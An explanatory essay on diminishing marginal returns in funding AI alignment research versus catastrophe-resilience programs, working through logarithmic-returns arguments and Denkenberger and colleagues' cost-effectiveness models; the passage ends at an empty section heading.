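# Diminishing Returns in Funding Alignment Research and Resilience Programs

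## What a returns curve is and why the next dollar matters

An activity has diminishing returns when each further dollar spent on it achieves less than the dollar before. People who compare ways of reducing the risk of a global catastrophe usually assume diminishing returns, and their results often depend on how fast they assume returns fall. A funder with one more million dollars might have to choose between alignment research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI, and resilience programs, which aim to keep people alive through a disaster of almost any origin. The right choice depends partly on how grave the dangers are and how good the work is, but also on how much money each field has already received and how quickly its good opportunities run out.

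Alignment research, one part of the field of AI safety, is work on making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers write specifications of how a model should behave, and some researchers measure and improve how closely models follow them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, including compliance with such specifications, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes. Adversarial robustness remains unsolved, and people can still craft inputs that make a well-behaved model misbehave. A million dollars might pay a few researchers for a year or two to search for such inputs and train models to withstand them.

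A resilience program helps society withstand or recover from a catastrophe. Examples include food production without sunlight, pandemic defences and backup for lost electricity. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues estimated that a shortwave radio network for a world whose electrical grids had failed, for example after an extreme solar storm, would cost about $5 million. Ten two-way stations would transmit across oceans to 4,000 smaller receivers, each with its own backup power. A receiver connected to a laptop and printer could print instructions, such as how to treat water or how to convert a car so that a large animal can pull it. The network would put 80% of the world's population within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, which is a day's travel without motors.

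### Average and marginal return

A returns curve is the assumed relation between the money spent on a field and the resulting risk reduction. The average return of a program is its total benefit divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the benefit of the next dollar, given the money already spent. The two are equal if the curve is a straight line through zero, but they differ, sometimes by a lot, if it flattens.

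Suppose program A has spent $10 million, and its successive millions removed 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 units of risk, 100 in all. Its average return is 10 units per million, but that average includes early gains that more funding can't repeat, and an eleventh million would remove 1 unit at most. Program B has spent $2 million. The first million removed 4 units and the second removed 3, and a third would remove about 3 more. B has roughly a third of A's average return but about three times its marginal return, so the next million should go to B.

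Published estimates contain gaps of the same kind. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that a full package of preparations for the loss of industry (the radios, tested instructions and government plans) would cost about $30 million, and that less than $100,000 had been spent directly on it. They assumed logarithmic returns, so each doubling of field size adds the same benefit and the marginal return is inversely proportional to field size. On that curve, the next dollar after the first $100,000 achieves about 50 times as much as the average dollar of the $30 million, and the last dollar about a sixth as much. The 300-fold fall from one end to the other is $30 million divided by $100,000, and involves no measurement of radios or farm tools.

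The difference between average and marginal returns matters much less over a shorter stretch of the curve. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) expected about 500 researchers to be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and supposed that doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Dividing 3% by 500 gives the average contribution of each added researcher. If returns are logarithmic, the first added researcher contributes only about 1.4 times that average.

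### How steeply returns fall

A single formula covers most of the curves in use:

marginal return = c·x^(−η)

Here x is field size, in money or staff, and c is a constant that sets how productive the field is at any given size. The exponent η (eta) sets how steeply the marginal return falls as the field grows. Doubling the field multiplies the marginal return by 2^(−η), whatever its starting size.

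| Steepness η | Usual name | Fall in marginal return when the field doubles | When it grows tenfold | When it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant returns | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | square-root returns | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| 1 | logarithmic returns | 50% | 90% | 99% |

With constant returns, total benefit grows in proportion to spending. With square-root returns, a field needs four times the money for twice the total benefit. Had Denkenberger and colleagues assumed square-root returns for their $30 million package and kept every other number fixed, the next dollar would have achieved about nine times as much as the average dollar in the package, and the last dollar about half as much as the average.

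*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this family of curves from the projects a funder could choose from. It assumes that funders start with the projects that do the most good per dollar and work down, and that the room for spending grows by a fixed multiple each time they halve the standard they demand. The marginal return then follows the formula above, and the multiple determines η. If halving the standard doubles the room for spending, η is 1; if it quadruples the room, η is 0.5. (In symbols, if the room above quality q is proportional to q^(−α), then η = 1/α.) A field with many middling projects therefore has a flatter curve than one with a few excellent projects and little behind them. Real funders follow this order only roughly, and the post's main stated reason for choosing a Pareto distribution is mathematical convenience.

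In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used η = 0.375 for the health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. At that value, doubling expected funding cuts the marginal return by 23%. These charities mostly deliver commodities at large scale. Open Philanthropy expected a steeper, roughly logarithmic curve for research and advocacy, which depend more on people. Alignment research and resilience programs may therefore have different values of η. Alignment research resembles the spending that depends more on people. Among resilience programs, buying 4,000 radio receivers looks more like buying malaria drugs, but testing survival instructions and negotiating plans with governments do not.

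The formula also breaks down for very small fields. When η is 1 or more, it gives an infinite total benefit for work that starts from an empty field. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This precaution is sensible, but it sharply lowers the estimated return on resilience funding. Under logarithmic returns, entering $1 million instead of $100,000 as the field size cuts the estimated marginal return by a factor of ten.

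### More important, more money, next dollar

People arguing about funding often confuse three questions that a returns curve separates: which problem has more at stake, which should get more money in total, and which should get the next dollar. Answering the first two does not answer the third.

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) gives the example of a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives and is choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancers killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries together. A year's preventive malaria medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. The grantmaker funds malaria first, until another dollar there saves no more lives than a dollar spent on cancer. After that, some of the money should go to cancer, though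 malaria ends up with a much larger budget. Economists call this equalizing marginal returns.

Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropy is rich enough to reach that point with malaria. Work on catastrophic risk involves far smaller sums. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million to the wider field of AI safety in 2025. A million dollars is a quarter of one percent of that figure, but more than ten times the cumulative direct spending that Denkenberger and colleagues counted for the loss of industry. In a field that small, returns fall substantially as a million-dollar grant is spent. If returns are logarithmic from a base of $100,000, the grant achieves only about a quarter of what the return on its first dollar would suggest. The funder should therefore compare what the whole million would do in each field.

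An example with invented numbers shows how the three claims can favor different fields. Suppose alignment research has received $100 million in total and resilience $1 million, and a dollar would achieve ten times as much in alignment research if the fields were the same size. With logarithmic returns, the hundredfold difference in size outweighs the tenfold advantage, so the next dollar achieves ten times as much in resilience. The two fields offer equal returns once resilience has received $10 million, and after that the funder should put ten dollars into alignment research for every dollar of resilience. Alignment research therefore achieves more per dollar at equal size and should receive ten elevenths of the total, but the next $9 million should go to resilience.

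Denkenberger and colleagues consider AI safety more important than preparing for the loss of industry and want more total money spent on it. Yet their models give about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparing for the loss of industry. That figure does not account for errors in the models themselves.

### Why neglectedness depends on the curve

Funders rarely have a returns curve to hand, so many of them score problems on importance, tractability and neglectedness instead. 80,000 Hours, which calls the first two scale and solvability, defines them so that they multiply into the quantity a funder wants:

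good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the field's resources would solve. Neglectedness enters the product as one divided by the field's current resources, because an extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small field's resources than of a large one's.

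This arithmetic holds for any curve because the middle terms cancel. The assumption comes in when someone treats tractability as a fixed property of a problem and lets neglectedness vary. For the power-law family, tractability in this sense is proportional to x^(1−η). When η is 1, a doubling solves the same amount at any size, so neglectedness counts in full. When η is 0, tractability grows in proportion to the field's size and cancels neglectedness. Being 100 times smaller than another field multiplies a field's marginal return by 100^η, which is 100 under logarithmic returns, 10 under square-root returns and 1 under constant returns. In the invented comparison above, the funder would be indifferent between the two fields under square-root returns and would give every dollar to alignment research under constant returns.

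In the scoring tables of 80,000 Hours, two points stand for a factor of ten. A problem with $1 million of direct annual spending scores six points more for neglectedness than one with $1 billion, which is a thousandfold advantage. Anyone who then gives both problems the same tractability score is assuming logarithmic returns, even if they don't realize it. 80,000 Hours makes this assumption deliberately because it thinks logarithmic returns are the most likely case.

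*Against neglectedness* objects that the neglectedness heuristic ignores how steeply returns diminish, even though its relevance depends entirely on that slope. The essay also points to causes in which progress does little good until all the parts are combined at the end. Part of the radio network is like this, since receivers are useless without a transmitter, and both are useless without instructions worth sending. Over that range of spending, the marginal return rises with each dollar, and no positive η describes it. 80,000 Hours says that returns might increase at very small scales, but doubts even that, because the first work on an untouched problem also reveals whether the problem is worth pursuing.

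Oehlsen uses the three criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when estimating it directly is too hard or too error-prone. For example, philanthropic spending on lead exposure came to about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. Oehlsen takes the ratio as a hint that there might be cheap opportunities, but says it is no evidence of tractability either way. That evidence came from projects such as one in Bangladesh, where researchers and the government tested turmeric in markets, pressed suppliers and fined offenders. The share of samples contaminated with lead fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

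A small budget can also be a sign that a field offers poor returns. 80,000 Hours counts neglect in a problem's favour only when others have passed it over for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations. If well-informed funders who share the donor's values have looked at a field and decided not to fund it, the field probably has a low c, and the marginal return can then be poor even on the first dollar.

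## Why many models assume logarithmic returns

The scoring tables of 80,000 Hours and the models of Denkenberger and colleagues both assume that η is 1. The usual theoretical case for that value comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who developed it in a series of posts in 2014 and 2015. He first argued that logarithmic returns are a sensible expectation for a single problem of unknown difficulty, and later that a field of many different problems should actually show them. The two arguments have different premises, which alignment research and resilience programs do not meet equally well.

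### One problem of unknown difficulty

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) observes that nobody knows, even to the nearest order of magnitude, how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner could estimate its cost fairly well. As a simplification, the paper assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total amount of resources needed to solve it completely, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing.

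If a planner knew how much money a solution would take, the returns curve would have a single step at that amount. Without knowing the amount, the planner can only say how the chance of success grows with spending. Suppose the amount is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between $1 million and $10 billion.

| Total spending rises | Chance of success rises | Average gain per extra million |
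|---|---|---|
| from $1 million to $10 million | from 0 to 25% | 2.8 points |
| from $10 million to $100 million | from 25% to 50% | 0.28 points |
| from $100 million to $1 billion | from 50% to 75% | 0.028 points |
| from $1 billion to $10 billion | from 75% to 100% | 0.0028 points |

Each range adds the same 25 percentage points but costs ten times as much as the range before. For a lower limit a, an upper limit b and a total x between them, the general formula is

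chance of success = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

and the slope of that curve is

marginal chance = 1 ÷ (x · ln(b/a))

In the example, ln(b/a) is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. An extra $1 million adds about 0.11 points when the total is $100 million, and half as much when it is $200 million. Every doubling of the total adds 7.5 points. The marginal return is a constant divided by field size, so η is 1.

Cotton-Barratt reserves this model for planners who would put no more than about a 30% chance on the difficulty falling in any one tenfold range. Beliefs that vague cannot have a sharp peak, so giving each range equal odds is a tolerable approximation. In the case he graphs, the approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. If $100 million has brought no solution, the two lower ranges drop out, and the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises from 7.5% to 15%.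 The chance of success per extra dollar is still inversely proportional to the amount already spent, x. The same is true if the planner starts from a Pareto distribution, which sets no upper limit on the difficulty.

Extra research funding mostly brings a solution forward. Cotton-Barratt derives a formula for the value of this in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). It multiplies the annual benefit of a solution by the chance of finding one before total spending reaches b, then divides by annual spending times ln(b/x), where x is total spending so far. For fusion, he uses a benefit of $1 trillion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level, which gives $22 of benefit to society per dollar. If the same 50% chance required 10,000 times the present total, the result would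 only halve, to $11. Much of the appeal of assuming logarithmic returns is that the planner's least certain estimate, how much work remains, has little influence on the result because it enters through a logarithm.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post from 2022, relies on the same insensitivity. Its baseline is a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources, so a solution is expected by the time resources have grown about a thousandfold. A problem ten times less tractable would have only a 10% chance of being solved after the same increase, and the post argues that few solvable problems are that hard. One commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", which people can depart from once they understand a problem's structure. The curve therefore describes the planner's beliefs about the problem.

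### Many problems in one field

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes the stronger claim that in fields with many different problems, such as a research area or a group of related policy campaigns, the benefits themselves should grow roughly with the logarithm of resources. The derivation in a companion post, *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, assumes that the problems differ in cost by several orders of magnitude, that costly and cheap problems are equally valuable on average, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest.

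A field might have thirty problems, each worth one unit of benefit if solved. Ten cost $100,000 each to solve, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. If researchers solve the cheapest first, the first $1 million yields ten units, the next $10 million yields ten more and the next $100 million yields the last ten. The return per million dollars falls from 10 units to 1 and then to 0.1. This is the Pareto case, in which halving the minimum acceptable return per dollar doubles the amount funders can spend.

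If researchers divide their effort equally among all open problems, they still solve the easier ones first, even without knowing in advance which those are. Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, because few problems remained and each received a larger share of the effort. He suspects that this flattening is an artefact, since real fields often gain open questions as they grow.

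The premise about value matters more. If a problem costing 100 times as much were worth ten times as much, solving the cheapest first would give square-root returns, and if value rose in proportion to cost, returns would be constant. Another forum post, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, raises a more basic doubt. Diminishing returns follow if lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude, but a model that starts from such a spread largely "assumes the conclusion". Cotton-Barratt considers his assumptions reasonably representative of many real areas, but his derivation includes no measurements of how cost and value vary within a field.

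### Rescher's law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns in 1978, inferring it from the history of science. Rescher (2003) reports in *Epistemology* that the scientific literature grew by about 5% a year for two centuries, doubling roughly every fifteen years. The number of scientists and the money spent on research also grew exponentially, but by his account, great discoveries arrived at a steady pace. If effort doubles every fifteen years and the number of great discoveries in each fifteen-year period stays the same, then each doubling of effort brings the same number of great discoveries.

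Cotton-Barratt states the same link as a corollary, that when resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output grows linearly over time. He found Rescher's work only after his own model had led him to expect logarithmic returns. Rescher also concluded that if annual funding stops growing, cumulative effort takes longer and longer to double, and the rate of discovery falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

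Rescher's evidence for the steady pace is thin. He counts Nobel Prizes, academy memberships and honorary degrees, among other things, but the Nobel committees award at most one prize per subject each year, so that count would look steady however fast science moved. His theoretical argument has a similar weakness. He counts a finding as knowledge only if it enlarges the existing stock of information by at least a fixed percentage, and a logarithm follows from that definition.

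The choice of what to count can also change η. Rescher writes that the whole literature doubles every fifteen years, that merely important results double perhaps every thirty, and that only crucial insights arrive at a constant rate. If the size of the literature is used to measure effort, important results grow with the square root of effort, so η is 0.5, and crucial insights grow with its logarithm, so η is 1. Rescher himself switches from the logarithm to the square root when he writes that doubling knowledge requires four times the information. Under his logarithmic law, doubling knowledge from three units to six would require increasing information from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

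Agricultural research raises the same difficulty. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes data in which crop research grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields rose by a fairly constant 1% a year. The logarithmic law fits if the unit of output is a percentage gain. If the unit is tonnes per hectare, each 1% gain is larger than the last, so returns fall less steeply. A funder of work on catastrophic risk cares about how much the risk falls, rather than about papers or percentages, and it's hard to say which of Rescher's counts that resembles.

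Even if careful measurement showed that inputs grow faster than outputs, several curves could fit the data. The forum comment *constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs is the null* argues that examples of this pattern do not establish an exponential relation, and that a quadratic one might fit as well. It also gives a toy model in which each hour of work closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to a maximum. Steady progress in this model also takes ever more effort, but output cannot exceed the maximum.

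### The three examples

Cotton-Barratt offers three pieces of evidence beyond Rescher's. The closest to research is the approval of new drugs in the United States, where the annual number stayed roughly constant while spending on drug development grew exponentially. Recent figures mostly fit this pattern. The FDA approved 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46 novel drugs in the years from 2021 to 2025, according to SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*. That averages about 48 a year, a quarter above the FDA's average of 38 since 2007, so approvals have risen slightly. But approvals are a crude measure of benefit. Half of the 2025 drugs were designated for rare diseases, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, and each counts the same as a drug for millions of patients. Cotton-Barratt also accepts that easy discoveries running out may not fully explain the pattern.

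The second example is the experience curve, in which the unit cost of a good tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. To derive this pattern from the logarithmic law, Cotton-Barratt has to assume that effort spent on learning is proportional to production and that separate improvements multiply. Because of the second assumption, each doubling cuts cost by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount. At 20%, a cost of $100 falls to $80 and then to $64, so the first doubling saves $20 and the second saves $16. Returns are logarithmic when measured by the number of improvements, but they diminish faster when measured in dollars saved per unit.

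The third example is quality of life, which rises roughly with the logarithm of a person's consumption. People buy clean water before a mansion, so the example supports the idea that buying things with a wide range of costs in a sensible order produces logarithmic returns. It is only weak evidence about research, because shoppers, unlike research funders, know what their options cost and how much good they do.

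If the law holds in a field, a planner can use it to estimate marginal returns from a trend. Cotton-Barratt supposes that medical research grows by 3% a year and that this growth raises healthy life expectancy by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in cumulative research then adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14. Planners have no such trend for alignment research or resilience programs, because nobody can observe the risk of a global catastrophe falling from year to year.

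### Where the law fails

The formula cannot hold for the first dollars in a field, because the marginal return c/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. If doubling a field's funding from $1 million to $2 million removes 1% of a risk, the logarithmic law implies that every earlier doubling also removed 1%. The hundred doublings from less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar to $1 million would then have removed the entire risk.

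In Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems, the logarithmic formula overstates early returns. If researchers solve the problems one at a time, easiest first, the marginal return is 20 ÷ (20 + x) problems per unit of effort. The logarithmic formula that matches the later stages is 20 ÷ x, which is 10% too high at 200 units, twice the true return at 20 units, and 21 times the true return at 1 unit. Cotton-Barratt agrees that his theory breaks down at the beginning of a field, though he suggests that early returns may exceed the law. That can't be right for the very first dollars, because the return given by the formula rises without limit as spending approaches zero. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found that a square-root law seemed to fit the early phases of disciplines better.

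At high levels of spending, the logarithmic law predicts the same benefit from each doubling even after every problem has been solved. No program can remove more than all of a risk, so every logarithmic curve has to flatten or stop somewhere. In the four-range example, the curve stops at $10 billion.

Dependence between problems also changes the middle of the curve. Suppose that safety requires solving three separate problems, each with the four-range uncertainty described above, and that all three receive equal funding. The chance of solving all three is the cube of the chance of solving one. It is only 1.6% when each problem has received $10 million, 12.5% at $100 million and 42% at $1 billion. From the first tenfold range to the second, the average return per dollar falls by 30%, compared with 90% under the logarithmic law. Small fields therefore lose most of their advantage over larger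 ones, because early funding is rarely enough to solve all three problems.

Returns also depend on the order of work. If the researchers in the thirty-problem field picked projects at random and finished each one before starting another, their average return would be low but constant, at about 0.27 units per million. Something close to this can happen when funders follow fashion or personal contacts and nobody compares projects. Dividing effort among many problems keeps returns logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet shows, because researchers can then solve cheap problems without first finishing expensive ones.

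Some problems have a threshold that is known in advance. The commenter who described an ignorance prior gives the example of a COVID vaccine in early 2020. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would not have appreciably raised the chance of vaccinating the world, since neither sum could pay for distribution, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Cotton-Barratt's exceptions are similar. If a project includes a predictable task costing 1,000 units, no total below 1,000 can succeed. If a slow but certain method costs 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point. Other tasks, such as hauling away a large pile of rubbish, have no threshold and cost the same per unit throughout.

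### How well the two fields fit

Alignment research fits the single-problem argument better than most subjects. Describing human values precisely was one of Cotton-Barratt's original examples of a problem whose difficulty nobody knows, and informed people still disagree about whether making advanced AI reliable will take a modest extension of current methods or vastly more work. The argument fits less well if alignment has a deadline, because a solution that arrives after dangerous systems do may be worth little. In that case, the relevant field size is all the work done by the deadline, including work that others have yet to fund. If the field will grow tenfold before then, its marginal return on a logarithmic curve is a tenth of what its present size suggests.

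The argument about fields applies to alignment research if partial progress is valuable, and to some extent it is. Developers have improved how closely models follow specifications without solving adversarial robustness, for example. But the parts of the problem may depend on one another. A method for detecting deception is less useful if nobody can correct a deceptive model, and training that works on today's systems may fail on their successors. If safety requires solving several parts at once, η is below 1 over a long stretch of the curve, and a large field has less of a disadvantage than the logarithmic law implies.

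Cotton-Barratt's arguments apply only partly to resilience programs. They cover research and lobbying, but not known tasks whose cost planners can estimate, such as building radio receivers. Denkenberger and colleagues put their full package at $30 million, an estimate that a planner in extreme ignorance could not make. The argument from ignorance therefore supports their logarithmic curve only weakly. The argument about fields could still support it, but only if the package contains many separate tasks with widely different costs, each useful without the others.

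Resilience programs are also the smaller field, so estimates of their returns depend more on the part of the curve where the logarithmic law fails. A smoother alternative to 80,000 Hours' $1 million minimum is to replace c/x with c/(x + x₀), where x₀ is the spending level at which the logarithmic pattern begins to hold. If x₀ is $1 million, this lowers the estimated marginal return of a program that has received $100,000 about as much as the minimum does, but lowers that of a field that has received $100 million by only 1%.

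## The case that resilience wins because it is the smaller field

If returns to funding are logarithmic, the next dollar has a very high return in a field that has received almost nothing. Much of the published case for putting resilience ahead of AI safety rests on this. *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger 2018) compares preparations for a failure of world agriculture with an existing model of AI safety. Denkenberger and three co-authors then made similar comparisons in two journal papers, one on the loss of electricity and industry (2021) and one on food (2022). Three of the four authors have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that does most of this preparatory work and could gain from the funding they recommend. All the AI figures in these papers cover AI safety as a whole, which is broader than alignment research.

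### Food for years without sun

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could produce enough smoke to block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year of food, and Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war would then die. Resilient foods, which depend less on sunlight than ordinary crops do, include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The program would pay for research, pilot plants and plans for raising production quickly after a disaster. For example, factories that make fish feed from bacteria could switch to human food if someone had worked out the conversion beforehand.

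The model has two versions. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the survey version, taking several from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. His co-author Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the inputs for the expert version. Most inputs are ranges, which a simulation samples 32,000 times. The model measures losses as shares of humanity's long-term potential, meaning everything of value that people and their descendants might still achieve.

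| Input (mean) | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the program | $80 million, rounded to $100 million in the results | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the program averts | 30% | 20% |
| Annual chance of a 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
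| Potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the program averts | 30% | 30% |

In the survey version, multiplying the three nuclear-war figures (0.6%, 42% and 30%) gives an expected saving of about 0.08% of humanity's potential for each year of preparedness. Smaller shortfalls, which might follow a regional nuclear war or several failed harvests at once, add another 0.12%, so the expected saving over 20 years is about 4%. In the expert version, the expected saving is only 0.008% a year, nearly all of it from nuclear war, or about 0.6% over 75 years. The model also deducts a few percent at most for moral hazard, the possibility that a backup food supply makes governments less willing to cut their arsenals.

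Dividing cost by benefit gives a price per "world saved", a benefit equal to the whole of humanity's potential. With mean inputs, the food program costs about $2 billion per world saved in the survey version and about $7 billion in the expert version.

### Five hundred researchers and one doubling

The AI side of the model is based on work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It first estimates in two ways how much of humanity's potential AI puts at risk. One multiplies a 16% chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years by the 26% of that risk that comes from AI, which gives about 4%. The other is a direct estimate of 8%. The model gives the first estimate two thirds of the weight, so the expected loss is a little over 5%.

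Next comes the effect of one more researcher. With an eventual field of 500 people and a 3% gain from doubling their work, the figures given earlier, each added researcher averts 0.006% of the bad outcomes on average. The factor of 1.4 by which the first one beats that average follows from the curve. If the benefit of x researchers is c·ln(x), then

benefit of going from 500 to 1,000 = c·ln(1,000) − c·ln(500) = c·ln 2

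average per added researcher = c·ln 2 ÷ 500

contribution of the first added researcher = c ÷ 500

first ÷ average = 1 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44

The first added researcher therefore averts about 0.0087% of the bad outcomes. The model multiplies this by 2.3, because someone who joins now may draw others into the field. It counts only the first career's cost, $6 million, and Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the later recruits' salaries favors AI safety. With the mean inputs, saving a world through AI safety costs about $550 billion.

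The 500 careers at $6 million each come to $3 billion, so the paper describes its AI figure as the return "at the $3 billion margin". That sum is an estimate of all the work that will have been done by the time it matters. The donor's dollar is added to that total, after others have taken the best opportunities.

### The first, average and last dollar

Less than $1 million had gone directly into resilient foods by 2022, mostly as volunteers' time. Denkenberger and colleagues compare a dollar spent on AI safety with the next, average and last dollars of the food program. The ratio in the table is the mean return on food divided by the mean return on AI safety. The confidence is the model's probability that food has the higher return.

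| Dollar spent on food | Survey version: ratio | Survey version: confidence | Expert version: ratio | Expert version: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one, now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| The average one | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The last one | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The published abstract gives the same confidence figures as the table's first and last rows. However, one sentence in the authors' manuscript puts the value of a dollar spent now at 5 times the average in the survey version and 3 times in the expert version, while the table implies 20 and 10. The logarithmic curve shows that the table is right. Between $1 million and $100 million, the average return is ln(100) ÷ 99 of the return on the first dollar, so the first dollar achieves about 21 times the average. For a $40 million program, it achieves about 11 times the average. The last dollar achieves about a fifth of the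 average in the first case and a quarter in the second, and the manuscript's 5 and 3 may come from confusing these fractions with the multiples for the first dollar.

The ratios are less solid than the confidence figures. The mean inputs give prices of $2 billion and $550 billion per world saved, a ratio of well over 200, but the table reports 20. In the expert version, the same calculation gives about 80, but the table reports 10. For both reported ratios to be right, the mean return on AI safety would have to be better than the 95th percentile of its distribution, which is about $100 billion per world saved. A few extreme draws are probably pulling the mean up. These may come from the number of researchers, which the model draws from a normal distribution and then divides by, so a draw near zero makes each researcher look enormously productive. Denkenberger and colleagues also consider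 the confidence figures more robust, because the ratios are sensitive to how widely the inputs vary.

### What the curve adds

The 400 in the survey version is the product of two factors of 20. The first comes from the inputs and doesn't require a curve. People judged that $100 million would avert 30% of the harm from a food catastrophe, while another $3 billion for AI safety would avert 3% of the harm from AI. The second comes from moving from the average dollar to the next dollar, and it depends entirely on the logarithm.

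Assuming logarithmic returns raises the AI safety estimate by a factor of only 1.4 over a single doubling, from 500 researchers to 1,000, but raises the food estimate by a factor of 21 over a hundredfold range. If returns were constant, both factors would be 1, and the food estimate would fall roughly fifteenfold relative to the AI safety estimate. An error in the assumed curve therefore matters far more to the food estimate.

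The fields can be treated differently because a nuclear war could happen next year, so food preparations have to be judged by their current state, whereas AI safety work can accumulate until dangerous systems arrive. But future funding matters for food too. If governments or companies were going to pay for the program within a decade, a donor's first million would mostly make it happen sooner. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that this funding won't come by default, since disaster agencies and the companies that make bacterial protein do not plan for global catastrophes. They also attribute part of the high return on the first dollars to learning whether the rest of the program is worth funding. That is a good argument for spending a few million dollars, and it does not depend on exactly how fast returns diminish.

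These results depend heavily on the size of each field. The AI field, at $3 billion, is 3,000 times as large as a food program that has received $1 million. If both fields had logarithmic returns at every level of funding, a dollar of AI safety would achieve 3,000 times as much at $1 million as it does at $3 billion. In the survey version, the next dollar for food achieves only 400 times as much as the next dollar for AI safety at $3 billion. At equal size, AI safety would therefore be about 7 times as productive as food in the survey version, and 30 times in the expert version. Food comes out ahead because the difference in size outweighs this advantage.

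By the same arithmetic, if the food curve continued past the planned program, its return would fall to the level of AI safety once food had received about $400 million to $600 million in the survey version, or $100 million to $160 million in the expert version. Both ranges are far below $3 billion, which fits the view of Denkenberger and colleagues that AI safety should receive more in total. But they want most of the $100 million for food spent within a few years, because the catastrophes could come at any time and existing specialists, such as biofuel engineers who know how to turn fibre into sugar, could start as soon as they were paid. By their figures, AI safety was then receiving about $10 million a year, so food would have been the better-funded field for a while.

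### Loss of electricity and industry

The curve matters more in the 2021 companion paper. Denkenberger and colleagues combined nearly the same AI model with the preparations described earlier for a world without electricity (radios, tested instructions and government plans). They again used two versions. One drew on a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The other used Sandberg's estimates.

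| | Poll version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the preparations | $30 million | $50 million |
| Annual chance of losing industry worldwide | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Potential lost if that happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparations avert | 40% | 3% |
| Confidence that the last dollar beats AI safety | 88% | 50% |
| Confidence that the next dollar beats AI safety | over 99% | 99% |

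The largest disagreement is over how much the preparations would help. The conference audience thought the preparations would avert 40% of the long-term harm, while Sandberg thought 3%. He expected communications to fail in the affected areas, so instructions might never reach the people who needed them.

On Sandberg's inputs, the program's last dollar is about as likely as not to beat AI safety, while its next dollar does so with 99% confidence. Both results use the same assumptions about radios and governments. They differ because the model assumes logarithmic returns, so the marginal return falls 500-fold between the first $100,000 and the full $50 million. The food program depends less on this curve, because its last dollar beats AI safety in both versions.

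### What the estimates imply about the curve

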